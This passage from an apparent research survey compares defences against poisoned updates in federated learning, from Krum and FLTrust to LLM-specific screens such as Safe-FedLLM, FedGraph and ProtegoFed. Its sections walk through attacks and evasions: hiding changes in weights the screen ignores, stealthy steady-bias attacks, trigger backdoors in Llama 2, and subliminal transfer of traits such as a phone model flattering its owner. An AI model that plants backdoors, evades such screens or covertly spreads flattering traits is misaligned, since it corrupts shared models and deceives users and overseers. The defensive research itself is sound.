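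Krum compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n devices are malicious and gives each update Δᵢ a score:

score of Δᵢ = the sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to it

The term ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖ is the distance between two updates, measured across all the weights. The server keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With ten devices and f = 2, each score covers six neighbours. A device that reported 1.0 scores 0.08, and an attacker scores about 492, so the result is 1.0. According to the survey of poisoning by Zhang and colleagues, Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so ten devices can tolerate up to three attackers. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards less of what the devices learned.

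Krum has a weakness that grows with the size of the model. If honest updates vary independently by about σ in each of d weights, their distance from the honest average is typically about σ√d. An update that matched the average in every weight but one, and was off by σ√d in that one, would be no farther away than an honest update. In a model with 10 million weights, that single weight could be off by about 3,000 times the normal variation. Bulyan, a later rule, guards against this by selecting updates with Krum and then, for each weight, averaging only the values nearest the median. It needs at least 4f + 3 devices to tolerate f attackers, so ten devices could tolerate only one.

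Norm clipping limits the length of each update. The server chooses a maximum length M, shrinks longer updates to that length without changing their direction, and averages the results:

clipped Δₖ = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

With M at 1.2, each −9 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.56. The attackers still pull the average down, but f attackers among n devices can shift it by at most 2Mf/n compared with honest devices in their place. For one attacker among 1,000 devices, that limit is 0.002M, which helps explain why simple limits prevented most of the sabotage that Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated with very low shares of malicious devices. Differential privacy normally relies on the same kind of limit on each participant's contribution, so a keyboard model trained with it already has some of this protection.

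FLTrust uses information from outside the fleet. The server keeps a small clean dataset and trains the current model on it to get an update of its own, Δ₀. It then gives each device a trust score based on the angle between the two updates, rescales every device's update to the length of Δ₀, and takes a weighted average:

Sₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

result = Σₖ Sₖ · (‖Δ₀‖ / ‖Δₖ‖) · Δₖ / Σₖ Sₖ

The cosine is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict. If the server's own update is 1.0, the attackers get a score of zero, every honest report counts as 1.0, and the result is 1.0. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the server's data. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object in *XFED* that a trusted dataset violates the principle that the server should hold no client data. A company could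 avoid this by paying people to write messages, but they may not write the way users do.

All five rules work on individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation. Phones could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a compromised phone could skip that step.

### What happens to an honest minority

Now replace the two attackers with honest devices that report 5, perhaps because their owners write in a dialect the central model handles badly.

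| Rule | Two attackers at −9 | Two honest devices at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| Median | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Mean trimmed by two at each end | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping at 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| FLTrust, with a server update of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average of the ten honest reports is 1.8, and only the plain mean gives that value. The median would stay at 1.05 even if the two devices reported 500. The rules that protect best against attackers also limit the influence of the dialect speakers.

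The loss can be even greater with many weights. Suppose three phones have each learned a different new word, and each returns a change of 1 for its own word and 0 for the other two. The plain mean changes each word's weight by 1/3, but the coordinate-wise median changes none of them, because two of the three reports for every word are 0. In the next-word model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, each device also updated only the words in its own data, so the median would leave a word's weights unchanged in any round in which fewer than half of the selected phones had used it.

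FLTrust can fail in a similar way. If a phone learns only about words that never occur in the server's dataset, its update may be almost at right angles to the server's. Its trust score would then be close to zero, even though the phone has the kind of information the first premise depends on.

### The limit under uneven data

An aggregation rule that sees only the updates can't always tell attackers from honest outliers. Suppose the server receives eight reports close to 1 and two reports of 5. The right answer is 1.8 if the two devices that reported 5 are honest and 1.0 if they are attackers. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on them gives the same answer, which must be off by at least 0.4 in one case. An answer of 1.4 limits the error to 0.4 in either case. Using the median means assuming that outliers are attackers. Here the median is 1.05, which is off by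 0.05 if they are and by 0.75 if they aren't.

More generally, let a share δ of the devices report a value that differs from the others' by a fixed gap. Let ζ² be the variance of the reports when all the devices are honest. The same argument shows that no rule can guarantee a squared error below:

δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues proved a version of this limit for whole training runs in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). Their ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest device's update and the average honest update. Training should end where the honest updates average to zero, but in the worst case no method can guarantee that the squared size of that average falls below a constant times δζ².

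The limit vanishes if the data is even or nobody is malicious, but adding devices or giving each device more data doesn't lower it. In the single-weight version, if 20% of devices may be malicious, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of ζ. If only 0.01% may be malicious, it can be as small as half a percent of ζ. Sabotage is therefore a much bigger problem for ten hospitals than for a billion phones, if attackers are that rare among the phones. The limit applies to overall error, though, and a backdoor may need only a small change in weights that matter for a few inputs.

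Youssef Allouah and colleagues refined the result in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) by allowing honest devices to disagree more when the average update is large. In their condition, the average squared distance from the mean update is at most G² + B² times the squared size of that mean. No method can then give a guarantee once the malicious share reaches:

1 / (2 + B²)

Below that share, the unavoidable error is proportional to δG² / (1 − (2 + B²)δ). The breaking point is the usual one half when B is zero and a quarter when B² is 2. With 20% of devices malicious, the unavoidable error is three times as large when B² is 2 as when B is zero.

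Both results assume that the server has no other information. FLTrust can do better because its clean data helps the server judge whether 5 is a plausible report. Without such data, a rule that ignores any 10% of devices that disagree with the rest will ignore a dialect spoken by 10% of users.

### Small biases that pass every round

Attackers can do damage without sending outliers. If the two attackers in the example report 0.8, the lowest honest value, the median is still 0.95, just as it was when they reported −9, and nothing in their reports looks suspicious. The plain mean would be 0.96, so the median is slightly worse here than no defence.

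A bias of 0.05 is minor in one round, but it can recur in the same direction every round. Suppose honest devices correct a tenth of the central model's remaining error each time, while the attackers add 0.05:

next error = 0.9 × error + 0.05

The error reaches about 0.33 after ten rounds and settles at 0.5, ten times the bias in a single round. If honest devices correct only 1% of the error per round, it settles at 5. Biased labels produce the same pattern.

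The attack *A Little Is Enough*, which Gilad Baruch and colleagues published in 2019, works similarly. It places poisoned values close enough to the honest average that many honest devices' values are further from it. Ten attackers among 50 devices would stay within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the average, according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues give. Uneven data helps the attackers because it widens the spread of honest values, so a quarter of a standard deviation can do more harm.

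Centred clipping uses the history of earlier rounds by limiting how far each update can be from the previous round's combined update, rather than from zero. Devices also smooth their updates over several rounds, which makes a steady bias easier to distinguish from noise. This smoothing works better when participants join every round, as a group of ten banks might, than when they join rarely, such as a phone that takes part once a month.

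### A benchmark of 17 defences

Most papers test a new defence against a few attacks chosen by the researchers. Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison to compare defences under the same conditions. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They used two training algorithms and both even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 settings. Every device took part in every round. In a separate test, 5, 10 or 24 of 50 devices were malicious (10%, 20% or 48%). Even 10% is a thousand times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned updates in a large fleet.

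Eight of the attacks poisoned updates to lower accuracy. The other seven aimed for particular wrong answers, mostly through backdoors. These are the averages for the plain mean and the five rules:

| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Success of targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
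| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without attacks, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 across the defences. FLTrust prevented most of the damage from attacks on both datasets, but the test conditions were favourable because the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the devices' data. It should work less well for a company whose clean data differs from its users' data.

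How well a rule protects against sabotage is a poor guide to how well it protects against backdoors. Norm clipping was second only to FLTrust among these rules on sabotaged MNIST models, yet it barely reduced the success of targeted attacks. This makes sense, since a backdoor can enter through updates of ordinary length. Krum was worse than plain averaging against sabotage on MNIST, but it cut the targeted attacks' success on CIFAR-10 from 57.9% to 9.0%. FLTrust still let nearly half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed, perhaps because an update that trains the model on both the normal task and a backdoor points mostly in the right direction.

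Uneven data hurt almost every defence. To create it, Zhang and colleagues gave each device its own mix of categories. In the MNIST runs where devices took a single training step per round, accuracy under model poisoning changed as follows:

| Rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
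| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

The median was an excellent defence with even data, but with uneven data it gave accuracy only about five points higher than no defence, and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. Uneven data most helped the attacks that hide among honest updates. Under one of these, *A Little Is Enough*, average accuracy across the defences was 88.7% with even data and 31.6% with uneven data. Without an attack, uneven data lowered accuracy by only about three points.

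Targeted attacks leave ordinary accuracy mostly intact, so results under them show how much an aggregation rule itself can reduce accuracy for honest users. With single-step training on MNIST, Krum's accuracy under these attacks was 94.5% with even data, close to the plain mean's 95.2%. With uneven data, Krum's accuracy was 75.7% and the median's was 74.9%, compared with 94.7% for the plain mean. Much of that loss probably comes from the rules discarding honest updates. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, Krum again did worse than the plain mean, but the median did better, so the effect varies with the task.

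Two designs meant to fix known weaknesses had disappointing results. Centred clipping improved on the plain mean by only four to five points against model poisoning. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed for uneven data, averages updates in small random groups before applying a rule such as Krum, so that the rule's inputs are more alike. It had the lowest average accuracy of all the defences, at 38.5% on MNIST and 41.1% on CIFAR-10. One attacker can contaminate a whole group, so bucketing tolerates fewer attackers than Krum alone. With 50 devices in groups of two, it tolerates at most 11 attackers.

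As the share of malicious devices on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, average accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum but only about 1% with FLTrust, which does not need most devices to be honest. Krum's assumptions no longer hold at 48%.

### Six pitfalls in testing defences

Khan and colleagues examined how researchers had tested defences in 50 papers and found six recurring pitfalls, including the simple datasets and weak attacks mentioned earlier. They then re-tested several defences, usually with 20% of devices malicious. The table gives one result for each pitfall, for the trimmed mean unless otherwise noted.

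| Pitfall | How common it was | What re-testing showed |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that are hard to poison | About 30% relied on MNIST | An attack cost under 1% in accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Evenly distributed data | About 50% | Accuracy on clothing images under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% | An attack cut MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 slow rounds, but only from 98% to 96% over 50 fast ones |
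| No test on large fleets | About 76% | With few attackers in a large fleet, plain averaging lost no accuracy |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | On the most uneven clothing data, a stronger attack left 51% accuracy instead of 59% |
| No results for individual devices | About 96% | Most devices did worse than the overall accuracy under attack |

These pitfalls bias results in different directions. Easy datasets, evenly distributed data and weak attacks make a rule look better than it is. Slow training makes the attack look worse than it would be in practice, because the attackers get more rounds to do damage. Small fleets can bias results either way, because they give attackers an unrealistically large share of the fleet but also allow defences that depend on seeing the same devices every round.

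The large-fleet test used posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to train a small language model. The server selected 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds and combined their updates by plain averaging. Attackers did serious damage when they controlled 20% of the users but had no effect below a threshold, which the paper gives as 5% in one passage and 2% in another. Both figures are far above the 0.01% at which Shejwalkar and colleagues still measured some damage on image and purchase data, so the task can matter more than the aggregation rule.

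Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a minority. Khan and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 so that one category had ten times as many training images as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy with the trimmed mean fell from 68% to 48%. The average accuracy per category, which counts rare and common categories equally, fell further, from 52% to 27%. Accuracy on the common category was still 64.3%. If a keyboard model served one large language group and several small ones, a company that tracked only overall accuracy could miss most of the damage.

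They also designed an attack against FLDetector, which predicts each device's next update from earlier rounds and removes devices whose updates don't match. On FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by thousands of people, the detector missed every attacker. In a separate test, they added a little noise to the images or labels to make the tasks harder. The detector again missed every attacker on FEMNIST, but it caught all of them on the simpler MNIST and clothing images.

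Zhang and colleagues found that two crude attacks, random noise and reversed updates, were among the most damaging in their benchmark, particularly against defences that are designed to detect subtle patterns and have no firm limit on extreme values. A good test therefore includes both crude and sophisticated attacks. Mouri and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers can adapt well enough to get past many current defences without coordinating with one another or knowing which defence the server uses.

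These pitfalls remain. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still find that differences in datasets, data splits, attacks and measures make defences hard to compare. Dao and colleagues likewise describe tests of backdoors as neither standardised nor reliable. *StratFL*, a defence published in October 2026, was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten devices and 50 rounds.

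### From small images to language models

The theoretical limit applies to models of any size, so larger models still face the conflict between stopping attackers and learning from unusual devices. The benchmark scores are much less likely to carry over, and there is little reason to expect the ranking of aggregation rules to stay the same for a model that writes text. Even between two small image datasets, Krum went from doing worse than plain averaging against sabotage to doing better, and FLTrust's failure rate against targeted attacks more than doubled.

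Some differences suggest that these rules would work less well for language models than for image classifiers. The largest change to a single weight that Krum can let through grows with the square root of the model's size, and at 7 billion weights it is about 84,000 times the normal variation. Text data is also uneven because some words and subjects are rare, which tests with ten equally common image categories don't capture. And a choice among ten categories can be marked right or wrong, but the earlier refusal experiments showed that a language model can refuse questions about one political party while its helpfulness score barely changes.

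Benchmarks in which a tenth or more of the devices are malicious exaggerate the danger of sabotage to a large, well-guarded fleet. The Stack Overflow result suggests that plain averaging, ideally with clipping, may be enough to protect ordinary accuracy in such a fleet. However, the model in that experiment was tiny by current standards, and the test didn't cover backdoors.

If a rule can't protect a simple classifier of small images from attacks by 20% of devices, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better on a harder task. Success on small images is only weak evidence that a rule will protect a language model, and in direct tests on language models, rules of this kind have let poisoned updates through. Benchmarks are only starting to cover a broader range of tasks. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) includes news and film-review tasks with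 TinyBERT, a compact language model, but its main tests use plain averaging with no added defence against poisoning.

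## Screening individual updates and samples

In screening, the server, or software on the device, judges each update or sample and rejects or down-weights the suspect ones. Aggregation rules such as the median instead limit every device's influence without deciding who is dishonest. An accurate screen removes an attack completely and leaves unusual honest updates at full strength, which no aggregation rule can do, but an inaccurate screen discards honest devices altogether. The fourth premise, that the server can tell a bad contribution from a good but unusual one, depends on whether accurate screens exist.

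### A classifier trained on known attacks

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a screen for language models that learn from LoRA updates. They first measured how much harm gets through when the server simply averages the updates. Ten simulated devices held 500 examples each, and in each of 100 rounds the server picked three at random to train Llama 3.1 8B. Honest devices trained on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, while malicious devices trained on harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

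The team then sent the central model harmful requests. They scored the safety of its answers in two ways, using fixed rules that check for forbidden content and a language model as judge. They used a separate test to rate its usefulness on ordinary questions.

| Malicious devices out of ten | Safety by fixed rules | Safety by language-model judge | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.72 |
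| 2 | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.34 |

Usefulness went up even as safety collapsed.

With three malicious devices, seven established defences, including a version of Krum and the trimmed mean, barely helped, scoring between 51.5 and 61.7 on the fixed rules. Three versions of the new screen scored 84.4, 88.9 and 91.9 on the same pair of datasets, and the best matched the model trained without attackers.

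The screen relies on a probe, a small classifier that estimates from an update whether the sender is malicious. The probe uses only some of the LoRA weights in the model's first layer. It scales the changes in those weights to a total length of 1 and calculates:

s = σ(a · x + c)

Here x is the scaled list of changes, a is a list of learned weights, c is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Because x is scaled, the probe's output depends on an update's direction but not its size.

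The server converts these probabilities into trust weights for averaging, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If all three selected devices were malicious and each had a trust weight of 0.01, rescaling would raise each weight to one third, and the attack would take effect at full strength. To prevent this, the server skips any round in which the average trust weight is below 0.2 before rescaling.

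The probe must be trained on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. Tao and colleagues simulated these, using the same datasets as in the main test but different examples. Their results therefore show that the probe detects a kind of attack it was trained on. A company doesn't usually have samples of the attack it is about to face, and the tests don't cover attacks such as planting an advertisement or making the model refuse to discuss one political party.

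The results also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the same datasets and three malicious devices, two versions of the screen scored 69.0 and 70.4, while the third scored 97.9. Four of the older defences beat the two weaker versions, the best scoring 80.6. A probe trained for one model may not work on another. Every device also has to start from the same random LoRA weights used to train the probe, which Tao and colleagues concede may be hard to guarantee in practice.

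They report no test against attackers who know about the probe. If such attackers controlled the device's software, they could send first-layer changes copied from an honest update and put the poisoned changes in the other layers, which the probe ignores. This might weaken the attack, but nobody can tell by how much without testing it.

### Drift makes the screen go out of date

The probe's precision, the share of rejected updates that were malicious, fell steadily as training continued. As the central model changed and the learning rate shrank, the updates looked less and less like the ones the probe was trained on.

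To deal with this, Tao and colleagues freeze the server's trust scores after the first 20 of the 100 rounds in two of the three versions. A device that sends good updates for 20 rounds can then send anything in the other 80 and keep its full weight. In a large fleet, the server would select most phones for the first time after the freeze, so they would have no score.

Drift in the central model therefore weakens the defence meant to protect it. The loop is designed to keep changing the central model, so a company would have to keep retraining the probe, with new labelled attacks each time.

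The third version avoids the freeze. Each device trains a second set of LoRA weights under fixed conditions, only for the probe to check, and the server never adds them to the central model. This second set doesn't drift with the central model, so the probe stays reliable. This version gave the best safety scores on both models with these datasets. However, it doubled the number of weights to train and raised the memory required from about 21 to 41 gigabytes, which is practical for a hospital but not for a phone.

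The method also has a loophole because the device trains both sets itself. An attacker who controls the software could train the second set on clean data and poison only the one that counts. The method protects much better against people who can feed a device harmful data but can't change its code.

### Using a device's history

One version of Safe-FedLLM labels each of a device's ten training steps as good or bad and keeps running counts of both. In every round, it multiplies the old counts by 0.95 and adds the new ones. The device's trust weight is the good count divided by the total.

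Suppose a device has behaved honestly for a long time. Its good count settles at 10 / (1 − 0.95), or 200, and its bad count is zero. If it then attacks and the probe flags all ten steps, the counts become 190 and 10, so the device still has a trust weight of 0.95. It can attack for 13 rounds before its weight falls below 0.5. A shorter memory would lower the weight faster, but it would also lower an honest device's weight more after a single odd round.

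Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, avoid permanent bans for a similar reason. They ignore a suspect device's update for only one round, because attackers may alternate between good and bad behaviour and the screen may flag an honest device by mistake.

Screening by history, like centred clipping, works best when the same devices take part in every round. It can fail even when that history is available, as Khan and colleagues showed with their attack on FLDetector.

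### Clustering updates

A server can also look for attackers without labelled examples by comparing devices with one another. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that unusually close agreement between devices is a sign of an attack, because devices planting the same backdoor push the model in the same direction, while honest devices with different data push it in different directions.

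FedGraph links two devices if the cosine between their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each device by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, and how close it is to all the others. A clustering algorithm groups devices with similar numbers, and a valid group must contain more than half of all devices. Devices outside that group get no weight.

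In one of the paper's examples, four attackers were each linked only to the other three, and six honest devices had no links. The honest updates had little in common, but because the six devices had no links, they all got the same three numbers, and the algorithm put them in one group.

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with ten devices that took part in every round. Four were malicious, with half of their data poisoned. One backdoor made Llama 2 answer with an insult whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor worked 44% to 92% of the time with plain averaging, depending on the type of trigger, and never with FedGraph.

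The abstract reports attack success rates generally below 10%, but the detailed results include exceptions. Some backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests still worked about 20% of the time. Models backdoored to misjudge the tone of film reviews gave the attacker's answer for 29% to 50% of reviews containing the trigger. They gave that answer about as often without the trigger, so most of the remaining errors were probably ordinary mistakes.

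FedGraph caught a lone attacker only 30% to 40% of the time, because there were no other attackers' updates for its update to match. Chen and colleagues argue that a lone attacker achieves little, since the backdoor worked only about 10% of the time even with plain averaging. That holds for their attacks, but the 2018 model replacement attack, which scales up the attacker's update, needed only one device. Chen and colleagues found that this scaling quickly wrecked a language model, making it output "2024" repeatedly.

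Treating similar updates as suspicious also risks flagging honest minorities. Suppose two phones in a round belong to speakers of the same dialect and push the model in the same direction, while most of the others send unrelated updates. The two phones would look like a pair of attackers because their updates are similar.

FedGraph relies on most devices being honest. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on a few devices, at least two, that are already known to be honest. A phone maker could use its own test phones for this. The server reduces every update to a point on a plane, using the two directions in which the updates differ most, and groups points that lie close together. It decides what counts as close from the distance between the points of two known honest devices, and it treats the group that contains those points as honest.

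Honest devices with unusual data may lie just outside the group. EnCAgg generates artificial points around the group's edge and runs the clustering again, so that these points can link honest outliers to the group. The artificial points never enter the central model. To stop attackers from linking themselves to the group through a chain of their own points, the method rejects any point in the group that is more than three times the chosen distance from every known honest device.

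Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against sabotage, not backdoors. The attackers could choose to attack or behave honestly in each round. On small colour photographs, the attack *A Little Is Enough* reduced accuracy with plain averaging from 82.0% to 37.1% when 10% of devices were malicious, and to 16.8% when 60% were. With EnCAgg, accuracy stayed at 81.0% and 80.7%. No other defence in the comparison stayed above 21% when 60% of devices were malicious, because most of them need an honest majority.

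They also tried an attacker who knew the method and the honest updates, kept each poisoned update close to the honest group on the plane, and hid the damage in all the directions the plane leaves out. With 60% of devices malicious, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other defences. This is some of the better evidence for any screen, since the attack was designed to defeat it. However, it comes from one test with one kind of hidden attack, and the result may not hold for backdoors, which don't have to move the whole model as sabotage does.

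The known honest devices have to be representative of the fleet. If all the test phones belong to engineers at headquarters, updates from users who speak a different dialect could be too different to link to theirs, even through intermediate updates. FLTrust's clean dataset has to be representative for the same reason.

### Filtering samples on the device

Screening whole devices doesn't work if every device holds some poisoned data. This can happen when organisations collect data from the public and a few dishonest users contribute to all of them. Rejecting an organisation would then waste its good data, and there may be no clean organisations to keep.

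*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) filters individual samples before training begins. Each device calculates how every sample would change a small part of the model, then splits this change into frequencies, much as audio software separates bass from treble. A backdoor makes the model give one fixed output for many different inputs, and earlier research found that models learn such simple patterns mainly through low frequencies. Poisoned samples therefore tend to form a separate cluster.

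A device with few samples can easily cluster them wrongly, or keep the poisoned cluster instead of the clean one if most of its data is poisoned. To reduce these errors, each device sends the server the centre of its largest cluster. The server groups these centres, averages the main group and sends the average back. Each device clusters its samples again with this shared centre included, and keeps only the cluster that contains it.

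The test used 25 devices. On each device, 10% of the samples were poisoned to make the model add a malicious link to its answers. The filter removed 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples across four kinds of backdoor and four question-answering datasets, and no backdoor worked afterwards. Existing aggregation rules and update screens usually failed, and the backdoor often still worked more than 90% of the time. The filtering took about 13 seconds in total.

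The filter also worked when the devices' shares of poisoned data varied widely, but it discarded more clean data. On one dataset, the reported scores imply that nearly half of the removed samples were clean. When none of the data was poisoned, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

To get around the filter, Zhao and colleagues tried a trigger with four different outputs, which looks less like a simple pattern. The filter then caught only 62% of the poisoned samples, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a filter. An attacker who plants a false claim, such as a wrong closing time for a café, might avoid this tradeoff between evading the filter and succeeding, because the claim needs no trigger. The study didn't test such claims.

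The method assumes that the device runs the filter properly. That assumption suits a hospital with some dishonest data suppliers, but a phone's owner also supplies its data and might switch the filter off. When 40% of the devices were malicious in this way, the filter alone left a backdoor working 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed, which screens updates, reduced that to zero, so Zhao and colleagues recommend using both.

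### How many honest devices are lost

The new screens reject few honest contributions in their own tests. The figures for ProtegoFed are for samples, and the rest are for devices' updates. ProtegoFed's figure in the last column is calculated from its published scores.

| Screen | Share that was bad | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM, judging every step | 30% | 98% | 4.8% |
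| Safe-FedLLM, judging the final update | 30% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, with a second set of weights | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| FedGraph | 40% | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| FedGraph, very uneven data | 40% | 85.3% | 5.0% |
| ProtegoFed | 10% | 92–100% | 0–3.4% |
| EnCAgg | 10% or 60% | not reported | not reported |

The Safe-FedLLM figures are for BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat. With other datasets and numbers of attackers, the first two versions rejected up to 18% of honest updates.

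Older screens performed far worse. Chen and colleagues found that FLAME and FreqFed, which both cluster updates directly, rejected about half of the honest devices and caught less than a quarter of the attackers. Dou and colleagues ran seven older screens on five image datasets with no attackers, so every device rejected was honest. FLAME rejected 35% to 44% of the devices, and FLDetector rejected 32% to 48%. DeepSight, the best of the seven, rejected at most 8%.

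The paper's own screen, SafeFL, tests each device's model on 100 artificial examples and treats the device as suspect if its model does badly. The server generates the examples from how the central model changed over its first 25 or 30 rounds, so it needs no user data. One version of SafeFL keeps the devices in the largest cluster of similar scores, and it rejected at most 2% of devices when nobody was attacking. The other keeps only devices whose models do at least as well as the median. The paper reports that this second version accepted 92% to 99% of honest devices, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the rule as treating half the devices as suspicious in every round.

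When attackers are rare, even a low rate of false rejection can mean that most rejected phones are honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic share of malicious devices for poisoned updates, which would be 100 attackers in a fleet of a million phones. If FedGraph's average rates held there, it would catch about 96 of them and reject about 23,300 honest phones, so fewer than one in 200 rejected phones would belong to an attacker. In the ten-device test, by contrast, about 96% of rejections were correct.

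Rejecting 2.3% of honest phones at random would do no harm, but rejecting the same unusual phones every time could. If speakers of a dialect make up 2% of the fleet, a screen could exclude all of them and still have a false rejection rate of 2.3%. The published averages don't show which devices were rejected. FedGraph's results suggest that the problem is real, because on very uneven data its false rejections doubled while it caught fewer attackers.

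### Screening updates the server can't read

Safe-FedLLM, FedGraph and EnCAgg, like the aggregation rules, need to examine each device's update separately. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it.

In the version that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two phones' updates are 1 and −9, and their secret number is 37. The server receives 38 and −46, neither of which reveals the phone's update, but they add up to the correct total, −8. If the server rejected either one, the secret number would no longer cancel out and the sum would be useless.

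A company could apply secure aggregation to small groups of phones and screen each group's total. With groups of ten, though, the server would have to discard nine honest updates to remove one attacker's, and each phone's update would be hidden among ten instead of thousands.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a phone show that its update meets a condition without revealing the update. In *RoFL*, Hidde Lycklama, Lukas Burkhalter and colleagues used such proofs to limit the size of updates. Even a compromised phone can't produce a valid proof for an update that is too large. In *EIFFeL* (2022), Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues extended the approach to any check that the server publishes in advance. Using EIFFeL to train a small classifier of handwritten digits with 100 devices took 2.4 seconds per round.

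Proving that an update passes a check takes more work as the number of weights grows. The LoRA updates in the language-model tests contained 3.4 million weights for Safe-FedLLM and 16.8 million for FedGraph, far more than a small digit classifier has. Limiting an update's norm also does little against backdoors, as the benchmark results for norm clipping showed. FedGraph's check would be especially hard to prove because it compares each update with all the others.

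Apple and Google have used proofs of this kind on a large scale, but for a much simpler task than checking updates with millions of weights. Their COVID-19 exposure-notification system collected short lists of counts with Prio, a method by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh in which a phone proves, for example, that a hidden yes-or-no answer is 0 or 1. Such a proof can't show that the answer is true.

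The server can instead decrypt the contributions inside trusted hardware, as Gboard's new system does with samples. A screening program there could examine each contribution separately and release only the finished model. This is closer to everyday use than proofs for large updates. The main drawback is that users have to trust the hardware's maker and design, and so far Google has used this approach only for small models.

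Both remedies make the screening rule public. A phone needs to know the condition it has to prove, and anyone, including an attacker, can read Gboard's published programs. Tests against attackers who know the rule therefore matter most for private systems. EnCAgg and ProtegoFed include such tests, but Safe-FedLLM does not.

ProtegoFed's filter conflicts less with secure aggregation because it runs on the device before training. The server can still see the centre of each device's main cluster, though this reveals less than a full update.

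### Traits that pass through harmless-looking samples

Filters check samples for faults, but subliminal learning can pass on a trait through samples with no visible fault. In the basic experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model that prefers owls continues lists of random numbers, and a "student" copy of the same model picks up the preference by training on them. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

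A short calculation shows why a common base matters. Let the student's weights be w and the teacher's be w + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, with η the size of the step. The part of that movement that points toward the teacher is proportional to:

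Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, whatever the input, and usually moves it closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a formal version of this for a single small step. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because a change that produces a preference for owls in one has no particular meaning in the other.

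A phone's model that began as a copy of the central model and adapted to its owner has weights w + Δ. When the central model trains on text that the phone's model wrote, the central model is the student. A phone's model that had learned to flatter its owner could in principle pass on some of that tendency through recipe summaries, and a person checking the summaries would find nothing to remove. Different quirks on different phones should largely cancel out, but a quirk shared by the whole fleet would not.

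Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on the rank of the LoRA update, which determines how many weights the update contains. The untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it named them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Google's Gemma 3 also showed the effect, but Llama 3.1 did not, and preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred.

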